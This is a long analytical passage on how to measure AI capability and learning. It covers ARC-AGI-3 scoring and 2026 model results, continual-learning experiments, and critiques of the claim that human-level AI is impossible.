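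Any test samples a small part of the ability it is supposed to measure. An examiner who sees a student solve ten integrals can safely assume the student can also add fractions, because people learn fractions first and need them for integrals. A model may have learned in a different order, or seen the questions and answers during training, so the same score may justify a different conclusion.

GPT-4 got no marks for recognising letters within words, but two of the three for reading comprehension. A child who couldn't identify letters wouldn't be able to read at all. GPT-4 could because language models take in text as tokens and don't need to see the individual letters. The letter task therefore mostly tests a side effect of how the software splits up words, rather than a foundation of reading as it does for a child.

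The test setup can also lower a score. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. It scored 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. People keep their train of thought between moves without such help, so the lower score understates how well the model can reason.

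zxsimon adds two further doubts. Models sometimes do better or worse depending on how a prompt describes the stakes, so a score reflects both what a model can do and how well the prompt brings it out. There are also decades of research linking people's test results to their success at work, and very little of the kind for language models. zxsimon finds it odd to attribute cognitive abilities to language models at all, while granting that they behave in ways that would count as signs of such abilities in a person.

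There is some evidence that machine abilities rise and fall together, much as human abilities do. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, one by Ilić and Gignac and one by Ren and colleagues, which found that a variety of AI capabilities are highly correlated with the amount of computation used in pretraining. The correlation may only mean that larger models are better at most things, though, and it can't show that a particular memory test measures memory.

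Burnell and colleagues answer part of the objection by judging what a system can accomplish, regardless of how it works. For instance, they would ask a system to understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page, even though the system takes in the text directly. They also expect some human faculties to be irrelevant to machines, and machines to have some that people lack. This is a good reply to someone who thinks that only a human-like mind can have a memory, but it does not show that a system that passes twenty memory tasks would pass a twenty-first.

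Researchers need to test whether a score reflects the ability it is named for. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions and adding similar new ones, and Burnell and colleagues want each faculty tested in several formats. If a system's score stays about the same across these changes, it is unlikely to be the result of memorised answers or quirks of format. If the score drops sharply, as an earlier model's did on altered theory-of-mind puzzles, the original test measured something narrower than its name suggested.

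A tester can also check whether a system's score for a mental ability predicts its performance outside the test. Suppose ten systems take a set of planning tests, and then each organises a week of deliveries for a warehouse. If the systems with the best planning scores also deliver the most parcels on time, the tests measure something useful about machines, regardless of what they measure in people. If the two rankings are unrelated, a high planning score is not evidence that a system can organise the deliveries well.

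## Testing whether a system learns and adapts

A high score on a planning test shows that a system can already plan, but it is weaker evidence of how the system would handle a job that nobody prepared it for. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) divides definitions of AGI into those that require a system to do tasks from the start and those that require it to learn them.

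### Definitions that put learning first

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. This means the system has limited memory and computing power, has to respond in real time, and faces tasks its designers did not foresee. Wang would not count a route planner with a perfect map and unlimited time as intelligent, because it can check every route. A courier who has to guess from an outdated map, and guesses better after each delivery, fits the definition.

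Wang's definition excludes any system that never changes with experience, however well it performs. But it sets no level of capability, so a very simple adaptive program might qualify as slightly intelligent. Shanahan's definition of AGI sets one by requiring a system to be able to learn as broad a range of tasks as a person, though it may know almost nothing at first. Shanahan doesn't say how quickly the system has to learn, and one that learned extremely slowly would be of little use.

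### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned the idea into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", is the universal intelligence of an agent π.
- μ is one environment, such as a game or a maze, which gives the agent observations and rewards.
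- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit, so simple environments count most.

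Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it has to learn while it acts, and it loses reward if it learns slowly.

Suppose there were only two environments. A takes 3 bits to describe and B takes 5. A specialist earns full reward in A and nothing in B, while an all-rounder does fairly well in both:

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | All-rounder's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
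| A (3 bits) | 1/8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| B (5 bits) | 1/32 | 0 | 0.9 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.125** | **0.116** |

The specialist scores slightly higher because A is simpler and counts four times as much. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. If B took 4 bits in another language and A still took 3, the all-rounder would score 0.144 and win. In the full measure, the specialist would probably do badly in either language because it would earn little reward in the infinitely many other environments. The ranking of two more similar agents could still depend on the language.

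No computer can calculate the full measure. To confirm a value for K(μ), it would have to rule out every shorter program that might describe the environment. Some of those programs run for a very long time and some run forever, and no general method can tell which are which. The sum also has infinitely many terms.

Testers can only approximate a system's ability to learn and adapt by sampling environments. The AGI Society lists one attempt, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which generates interactive environments automatically and can test agents of very different speeds. The result depends on the program that generates the environments.

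Goldfeder and colleagues call the definition of universal intelligence infeasible because no system with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment. That is a good objection to using universal intelligence as a goal, but a measure can be useful even if no system can get a perfect score. The bigger practical problem is that the formula ignores how much computation an agent uses. An agent could think for a century before each move without lowering its score, whereas limited resources are central to Wang's definition.

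### Skill-acquisition efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet made efficiency central in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differed from that experience. Leaving out several details, his formula credits each skill in proportion to:

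difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

If two systems learn to play a new card game equally well, one after 20 practice games and the other after 2 million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure. A system whose designers built in the winning strategy gets little credit for playing it. Chollet was not very impressed by programs that mastered Go because they had played more games than any person could in a lifetime.

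The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This adds a requirement for efficiency to Shanahan's definition. The foundation's ARC-AGI tests are the best-known attempt to measure this ability.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The first two ARC-AGI tests used static puzzles, in which the test-taker infers a rule from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third, which consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the keys do, which objects matter and what counts as winning.

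The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that the games would draw only on basic ideas like solid objects, symmetry and gravity. Each game starts with an easy introductory level, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier. Of the 135 games, 25 are public and the rest are private.

A player's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. Thinking doesn't count as an action. For each completed level:

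level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

The formula divides the number of actions people need by the number the system needs, then squares that ratio. If people need 10 actions, a system that needs 20 gets 25 percent and one that needs 100 gets 1 percent. Squaring heavily penalizes trial and error. The formula caps the ratio at 1.15, so one lucky shortcut can't make up for many bad levels.

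Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels are worth 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the score. A system that matched people on the first three levels, took twice as many actions as people on the fourth and never finished the fifth would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47 percent.

The human figures come from about 500 members of the public, with ten people trying each game. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. The foundation says people can solve 100 percent of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of its ten players finished it. A typical person who tried all the games would therefore probably score below 100 percent, and a system that scores 100 percent has done better than most individuals.

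### From under 1 percent to 100 percent

When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 and 0.18 percent for two newer models. Scores then rose rapidly. The table gives results on private games under two setups. The standard setup keeps only the notes a model writes from one request to the next, while the provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

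| Month (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

Sources differ slightly on Fable 5.2's score on the standard setup. Mowshowitz reported 79 percent in November, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 81.2 percent. Fable 5.2 leads on that setup with either score. Its 97.7 percent score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the setup but lists the adapter scores for the other leading models.

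ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's jump to better logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The model solved five games that no system had solved before and worked out equations for reflections without being prompted.

GPT-6 Astra went further. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. These results contradict ARC Prize's prediction that AI would still need many more actions than people even after it could finish the games.

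Astra was much less cost-efficient. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the set's 55 games. People received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. A person still has the advantage by Wang's standard, which includes resources.

The score also leaves out experience from before the test. Chollet's formula divides by prior knowledge and experience, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions within each game. A model that had practised on a million similar games would need fewer actions, and would look like a faster learner than it was. The foundation believes that developers' models had, deliberately or not, trained on puzzles like those in its first two tests. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's own numbering of colours, which wasn't in the prompt. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 differ considerably from the public ones, which makes such practice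 less useful, but outsiders can't check how much a model has practised.

### What the gap between setups shows

OpenAI first raised the issue of test setups in July. Its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 percent under the official setup, which, according to The Decoder, discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a rerun that kept the reasoning and condensed older context. In the rerun, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

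ARC Prize answered that it used the same plain setup for every company to keep the comparison fair. Since testing GPT-6 Astra, it has published scores from both this standard setup and the adapter. The first compares models under identical conditions, and the second shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it.

The gap between the two setups is mostly evidence about memory, because GPT-6 Astra's weights and the games were the same in both. In the standard setup, Astra had to write down everything it would need later, and it sometimes lost track of what it was doing. With the adapter, which let it keep its reasoning, it scored 96.7 percent even with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7 percent at maximum effort on the standard setup. The adapter runs also took less than a third of the time.

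The standard score is still useful, because a system that works for weeks has to decide what to write down. Models seem to be improving at this, as the gap was 37 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra, 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra and less than 20 for Fable 5.2.

A model's score can also reflect help from a setup designed for the test. In early trials, researchers built software around Opus 4.6 to help it with a few public games. Its score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another game. Much of the intelligence behind the higher score came from the researchers. The provider adapter gives the model no hints about the games, so its scores are better evidence of what the model can learn.

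For the same reason, scores on the public games are weak evidence. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions and plan with it. This system scored about 99 percent without any change to the models' weights. But the researchers reran low-scoring games on a second model and kept the better result. The public games are also easier than the private ones, and ARC Prize has released software that scores 100 percent on them by replaying people's moves.

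Researchers also disagree about what a low score means. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that success depends more on perception than on planning, because a model receives the picture as a grid of numbers. The foundation thinks its early trials rule this out, since Opus 4.6 could evidently read the grid well enough once it had a good strategy. This result shows that perception was not an absolute barrier in that game, but a strategy may work partly by telling a model what to look for.

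### Why a full score is not proof of AGI

ARC Prize said at the launch that a full score would not prove AGI, and repeated this when Astra got one. The games have a narrow format and fixed rules, each has a definite way to win, and an action always has the same effect in the same situation. A new manager, by contrast, may have to choose the goal, deal with colleagues who change their minds, and wait months to find out whether a decision was right.

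Marcus (2026) agrees in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He was pleased that the model built explicit models of the games, which he had long argued AI would need to do, but he wants to know how robust the ability is. He expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

A fair criticism is that the foundation replaces its test whenever AI passes it. The foundation openly says that its tests measure a "residual gap" between AI and people, which moves as AI improves. Chollet has suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, a full score on one test is evidence of progress, but evidence of AGI would come from people trying for a long time to devise such tasks and failing.

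Faisal reports that the next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will test whether systems can invent new ideas. It may not fit the rule, because most people find that hard too. A low score might therefore not reveal a gap between AI and an ordinary person.

ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't test whether a system remembers the next day what it has learned, and this limit matters more for using a system at work. People can finish most of the games in a few minutes, and no game requires anything learned in an earlier one.

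### Learning that lasts

A test of lasting learning must at least measure whether experience with earlier tasks improves the system's first attempt at a later one, and whether the system has become worse at anything it could do before.

The experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues illustrates the first measurement. Replaying past attempts produced about nine-tenths of their agent's total gain on new tasks, so the agent clearly improved at its job even with frozen weights. Weight updates added the rest, but they came on top of replay and might have done more alone. *Learning on the Job* also found a large gain in an agent that stored what it learned from corrections.

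Two experiments from 2025 on fairly small models illustrate that updating weights is harder than it sounds. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues tried to teach a model the contents of a passage so that it could answer questions without seeing it. The model answered 32.7 percent correctly before training and only 33.5 percent after training on the passage itself. The researchers then taught it to write its own study notes, spelling out what the passage implied, and trained it on those, which raised its score to 47 percent. When they gave it one passage after another, however, it gradually got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

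Lin and colleagues measured this kind of damage in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. They taught a model new facts and then checked how well it still answered a separate set of general-knowledge questions:

| Method of updating | Fall in score on the older questions |
|---|---|
| Change all the weights | 89% |
| Train a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 71% |
| Change only the memory slots most specific to the new facts | 11% |

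The model learned the new facts equally well with the most selective method, so learning does not have to cause heavy forgetting. But the experiment covered only one kind of factual knowledge. Over a year, an employee also learns habits, judgement and physical skills, which are harder to assign to a few memory slots.

Memory systems store what an agent learns without overwriting its weights, and they now do well on unfamiliar games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tries a few actions at a time and saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files. These files remain available when the context window fills up and the agent has to start a new one. Using a compressed open model on a single graphics card with no internet access, the agent scored 75.6 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard. Its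 weights were not trained on the test games, but some competition entries used weights that Frieder had improved beforehand with reinforcement learning, so the files don't account for all of the agent's performance.

GPT-6 Astra made even more elaborate files when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program for finding its way, then one for combat and one for predicting patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. This is cumulative learning, but within a single game. To show that the learning lasts, a tester would have to give Astra a different maze a week later and see whether it reuses the programs.

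### Do long inputs and stored notes count?

Under ISO/IEC 22989 they probably don't, because its entry for continuous learning requires training. Researchers disagree about whether they should.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued against them in 2025 with an analogy to a saxophone teacher who lets each student try once, sends them away after the first mistake, and gives written instructions to the next student. Nobody would learn to play, however good the instructions became. Some skills consist of many small adjustments that people can't put into words, and a frozen model that relies on its notes is in the same position as each new student.

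Notes also get harder to use as they pile up, because long inputs take a lot of computation and the system may retrieve the wrong lesson. Hendrycks and colleagues, who gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing memories, would class many of these note-keeping systems as contortions that hide a missing ability.

By contrast, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* accepts that learning can take place in an agent's memory. People rely on notebooks, case files and calendars, and we would still say a doctor has learned about a patient if the details are in a folder. Notes also have practical advantages. A manager can read them, correct a mistaken one, delete a confidential one or copy them to another agent, none of which is easy with a model's weights.

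The results so far support counting notes as learning when assigning a capability tier. If an agent does better on a new task next month because of what happened this month, its capability has increased, wherever the lesson is stored. But if Patel is right, notes will work better for facts and procedures than for skills that depend on practice. The evidence above doesn't rule this out, because it comes mostly from code, games and other work that is easy to describe in words. To find out, a tester should include some tasks that are hard to explain, such as matching an editor's taste or judging when a customer is about to lose patience.

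### Replacing AGI with adaptable specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, propose replacing AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills.

Goldfeder and colleagues start from the claim that human intelligence isn't general. Magnus Carlsen is the best chess player in history, but he is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary software beats him easily. On this view, people feel general because they can't perceive what they are unable to learn. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, objects that the human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people never have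 enough of these.

Their second claim is that a system with limited resources does better by concentrating on a few tasks, as AlphaFold did with protein structures. Training on unrelated tasks can make a model worse at each. They conclude that one AI should fold proteins and a different one should fold laundry. But they also count a model that sends each request to a specialised part of itself as specialisation. A single product could then do both jobs, and the dispute would be about its internal design.

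Recent results also count somewhat against the second claim. GPT-6 Astra, a general model, scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, while the winning competition entry, built for the test, scored 72.6 percent. The comparison isn't fair, because the competition limited entrants to modest hardware, but being general evidently did not stop Astra from adapting quickly.

The proposal also includes a technical argument against today's language models. If a model has a fixed chance e of a fatal error at each step, its chance of completing n steps is (1 − e)^n. With a 1 percent error rate, it would have a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps and almost no chance of completing 1,000. The arithmetic is right, but METR's results don't fit the assumption of a constant risk, because agents' success rates fall far more slowly than the formula predicts as tasks get longer.

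Speed of learning is worth measuring, and many capability scales neglect it. As a replacement for AGI, however, the proposal keeps most of the old difficulties. Goldfeder and colleagues reject definitions based on performance because testers would need an endless list of tasks, but measuring learning speed also requires choosing tasks, and "any task humans can do" is just as endless. They leave "useful" undefined, set no time limit for learning, and don't say whether speed is measured in hours, examples, actions or dollars. Astra would beat people at the ARC-AGI-3 games if the unit were actions and lose badly if it were dollars.

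### Separating fast adaptation from lasting learning

A tester can measure both learning and adaptation with one experiment. Suppose a company wants to know whether an assistant will learn the company's unusual system for handling returns.

1. Invent a task with rules the system can't have met in training, and prepare many different examples of it. Keep them private.
2. Test the system once before it has any experience of the task. This is the starting score.
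3. Let it practise with feedback in one session, and record how many attempts it needs. Give a group of people the same practice and the same tools. The improvement is adaptation within the task.
4. End the session and clear the context. Keep only what the product would normally keep, such as its notes or updated weights. Give it other work for a week.
5. Test it on new examples of the same task, without further practice. Any advantage over a fresh copy of the system is learning it has kept.
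6. Test its first attempt at a related task, such as handling repairs, and compare that with a fresh copy too. An advantage shows that the learning transfers.
7. Repeat some older tests, to find out whether it has become worse at anything.
8. Remove the notes and repeat the last three steps, then restore the original weights and do the same. This shows where the system stored what it learned.

Two invented systems show why one score isn't enough:

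| Test | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 30% | 30% |
| End of the practice session | 90% | 60% |
| New examples a week later | 30% | 55% |
| Related task, first attempt (fresh copy: 30%) | 30% | 45% |
| Older tests (90% before practice) | 90% | 84% |
| New examples with the notes removed | 30% | 30% |
| Older tests with the notes removed | 90% | 90% |

System A learns quickly but forgets everything. It would do well on ARC-AGI-3, but the company would have to teach it the returns system again every morning. System B learns half as much in the session but keeps 25 of the 30 points it gained, and half of the gain carries over to repairs. Everything it learned is in its notes, including whatever made it worse at its older work, so the company could probably repair that damage by editing them. This would be much harder if the lessons were in the weights.

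## Weighing arguments that human-level AI is impossible or ill-defined

Some critics think that no test, of learning or anything else, could put a system in the human-level tier. Some of them argue that nobody can build such a system, and others argue that the tier has no clear definition.

Arguments that human-level AI is impossible are based on different supposed obstacles. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts the arguments about language models into five types. Human-level language might be impossible to compute, or computing it might take impossibly long. It might be feasible to compute but not to learn from a realistic amount of data. The models might lack the capacity to represent it. Or producing language might not be a computational process. Guerzhoy found that a surprising number of the arguments are about learning from data, however their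 supporters word them.

### A proof about learning human behaviour

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), contains the most rigorous argument about learning. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person could exist, but they argue that no one can find one through machine learning in a realistic time. They conclude that the AI systems of the next few decades will be "decoys" at best.

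Their thought experiment gives a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia has flawless data about what people might do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The formal problem, AI-by-Learning, has these parts:

- s is a situation, described in n bits.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains the ones people might show in situation s.
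- D is the distribution that supplies the examples of situations and behaviours.
- K is the length of the longest program Dr. Ingenia can store.

The task is to find a program A, no longer than K, for which:

probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If people might do 4 of 16 possible things, a random choice looks human 25 percent of the time. The program has to beat that by a margin, ε(n), which can be tiny and can shrink as situations get longer, though no faster than some fixed power of 1/n, such as 1/n². The learning method doesn't have to work every time.

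A method is tractable if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n³. Computer scientists call this polynomial time. To show that no tractable method exists, van Rooij and colleagues borrow a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The puzzle is to work out which. The proof then goes as follows:

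1. Suppose that a tractable method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle, and treat its inputs as situations and its answers as behaviours.
3. Run the method many times, test each program it produces on fresh examples, and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists. Otherwise, it doesn't.
5. This procedure would solve the puzzle in polynomial time, with a high probability of being right. But the puzzle is intractable, so the method can't exist.

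Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that the puzzle is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The last step is therefore a contradiction only if no fast algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can solve every problem in NP. This assumption, written NP ⊄ BPP, is unproven, but most complexity theorists believe it.

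### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

In October 2026, AI disproved a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, where c is a fixed number above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula whose clauses each have three parts.

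OpenAI's algorithm beats that limit. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on two complexity theorists' blog, Computational Complexity, gives its running time as roughly 2^(n log log n / √(log n)). Anthropic published a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model discovered.

The new running time is below exponential but still far above polynomial. For n = 10,000, n³ is a trillion, 2^√n is about 10^30, and 2^n has more than 3,000 digits. OpenAI's bound grows faster than 2^√n. The proof by van Rooij and colleagues assumes only that polynomial time is unattainable, so the refutation does not affect it.

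The refutation does remove some support for a looser claim by van Rooij and colleagues, that scaling up to real-life situations must take an "astronomical" amount of resources. NP-hardness alone doesn't establish how far beyond polynomial the running time grows, and the hypothesis was a common reason to expect exponential growth. But the refutation hasn't made anything easier in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

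### Guerzhoy's reply to the proof

The proof is weak because it uses D for two different things. In the story of Dr. Ingenia, D supplies examples of human behaviour, but in step 2 it supplies the puzzle's contents, which need not resemble anything a person would do. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that a method could learn well from human data and fail on the puzzle. The proof shows that some data are too hard to learn from, which computer scientists already knew.

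Human data are highly structured. For instance, a record of people's chess games follows the rules of chess. Learning methods can use such structure, as convolutional neural networks do with photographs.

Guerzhoy demonstrates the flaw by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no machine can feasibly learn to label the photographs, which neural networks have done well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Either the proof or the way it represents the learning problem must therefore be wrong.

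The same mistake is possible with any NP-hard problem, because NP-hardness is about the worst cases. A proof that 3-SAT is hard in general doesn't show that a particular formula is hard, and some formulas are easy to solve. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) describes AI as already providing most of the benefits people would expect if every problem in NP were easy, while encryption remains secure.

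A defender could try to repair the proof by finding some human behaviour that is unlearnable. For example, people can encrypt a message by hand, and the result may look random to anyone without the key. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for complicated procedures, and data that include their working may be much easier to learn from. The training data may also contain code for the procedure. If the key is secret and missing from the data, a machine will fail to predict the message, but so would another person.

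Hirahara's paper points to a further weakness. When a perfect program exists in the hard cases, it computes a simple linear function, and Gaussian elimination, a textbook method, easily finds a function that fits the data. The hard part is deciding whether a program of the permitted length can compute such a function. Developers have limited memory too, but they don't need the shortest program that works, and van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge that an engineer can buy more space.

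Guerzhoy's reply refutes the proof but, as he acknowledges, doesn't show that human behaviour is learnable. Whether it is learnable is still an open mathematical question.

There is plenty of practical evidence, however. By Pachocki's figures, one OpenAI model has a loss of 0.76 per token, so it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, although its vocabulary has many thousands. Writing is a kind of human behaviour, so on text the model is far above the proof's very low bar. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that text is only part of what people do, and that their theorem is about what happens as situations become ever more complex. No result from a single model can refute such a theorem. But people only deal with situations of limited complexity, and a system can reach the human-level tier by matching people in those situations.

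The proof is also about resembling people, whereas most tiers depend on performing as well as they do. Playing unlike a person doesn't lower Stockfish's chess rating. Anthropic's model had no human solution to copy when it found its algorithm for 3-SAT. This evidence comes from just one field, but it shows that a system can match or exceed people at a task without reproducing what they do.

Guerzhoy's 2026 paper adds an argument from evolution. If human language came from an ordinary physical process, and no such process could feasibly produce it, then something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He thinks it is more reasonable to doubt the complexity assumptions. This is a good reply to the claim that no feasible process could produce human-level intelligence. It is less effective against van Rooij and colleagues, who discuss learning from examples of behaviour, because evolution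 worked differently and had billions of years.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith make a broader argument that AGI is impossible in their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Matching human intelligence in a machine, they say, would require a mathematical model of the brain and nervous system. This is a complex system whose parts change as they interact. Its behaviour depends on its history and surroundings, and it can enter states that nobody could have listed in advance. They think mathematics cannot model such a system well enough for a computer to do what it does.

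Machine learning doesn't solve the problem, in their view, because it needs examples that are representative of what comes later. In a conversation, for instance, each remark changes what the next one can mean, and two people can take a discussion somewhere no earlier discussion has gone. A system trained only on past conversations would then be unable to follow it.

The best reply to Landgrebe and Smith is to reject their first premise, that a computer needs an accurate mathematical model of people to match their abilities. Engineers built aircraft without a complete model of a bird, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how every atom moves. A system could likewise draft contracts as well as a lawyer without copying the lawyer's brain. People also hold conversations without an accurate mathematical model of one another, so conversation evidently doesn't require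 one. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that people aren't computers, but they would then need to show which tasks a computer can't do without such a model.

A 2019 paper argued that no computer could pass the Turing test, because human dialogue varies too much and keeps changing. Language models have since passed several versions of the test, which is strong evidence against that prediction. The longest and most hostile versions are still a challenge, so a defender could limit the argument to conversations or projects that last weeks.

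In that narrower form, the argument describes a real difficulty. A model with frozen weights becomes outdated as the world changes, and models have been weak at long projects. But the length of the tasks they can complete grew quickly in 2026, and agents can now learn from notes on earlier work. These results make it hard to believe that complexity sets a fixed limit below the human level, though they don't prove that the remaining problems are solvable.

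### What the Chinese room can and cannot exclude

Searle's Chinese room argument assumes that manipulating symbols according to rules is never enough for understanding. Even if that is true, it doesn't affect a capability tier, which depends only on the room's answers. Someone could deny that machines understand anything and still rate a machine Expert at translation.

Searle's argument would apply equally to a machine that never failed. People sometimes use it to predict that a machine without understanding will fail on unfamiliar problems, but that prediction isn't part of the argument. The prediction may be true of some machines, and testers can check it by giving a system unfamiliar problems.

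The results of 2026 therefore have no bearing on Searle's premise. A proof that settles an open problem is still a string of symbols, so a supporter of Searle can accept that it is correct while denying that the machine understood it.

The argument would matter for a definition that required an inner mental state. IBM's definition of super AI is one example, because it includes having emotions and desires of its own. South Korea's legal definition of AI, which mentions understanding language, would be another if a court took "understanding" in Searle's sense. No computer program could meet that part of the definition on that reading, which is a good reason to think the legislators meant an ability rather than a mental state.

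### AGI as a poor goal for research

Critics of the definition don't have to show that anything is impossible. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the idea of AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. They describe six traps:

- Using the same term makes people believe they agree when they don't.
- A vague goal encourages badly designed experiments.
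- Researchers treat a choice about values as if it were purely technical.
- A goal can become popular through luck and financial incentives instead of merit.
- Researchers put off deciding what kind of generality they want, and why.
- The people and academic disciplines outside the field have little say.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would replace the goal of AGI with several specific scientific, engineering and social goals. If the field needs one unifying goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". That goal is at least as vague as AGI, and people disagree about it more, but it makes the choice of values explicit.

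The case holds only if a research goal needs more agreement and precision than AGI provides. The AGI trigger that OpenAI and Microsoft eventually dropped from their payment terms is good evidence for the first trap.

Progress in 2026 provides evidence on both sides. Companies that said they were pursuing AGI built models that solved famous problems, so a vague aim evidently didn't prevent good research. But 3-SAT is the kind of specific goal that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend, with a precise statement and a proof that a computer can check. Nobody knows what the same money and talent would have achieved if the field had worked towards goals like that.

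None of this makes a tier unusable for classification, because a bad goal can still be a clear category. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's definition of AGI, for example, sets a percentile, a share of tasks and a maximum cost, and a tester could apply it without believing anyone should try to build such a system. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give classifiers a reason to state their definition, but not to abandon the tier.

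### Specialised humans and moving criteria

Another objection is that human intelligence isn't general, so a machine that matched it wouldn't be general either. Gopnik makes a version of this argument, and Goldfeder and colleagues start from it when they propose replacing AGI with adaptable specialists. The objection depends on "general" meaning good at every possible task, which a tier based on matching people doesn't require.

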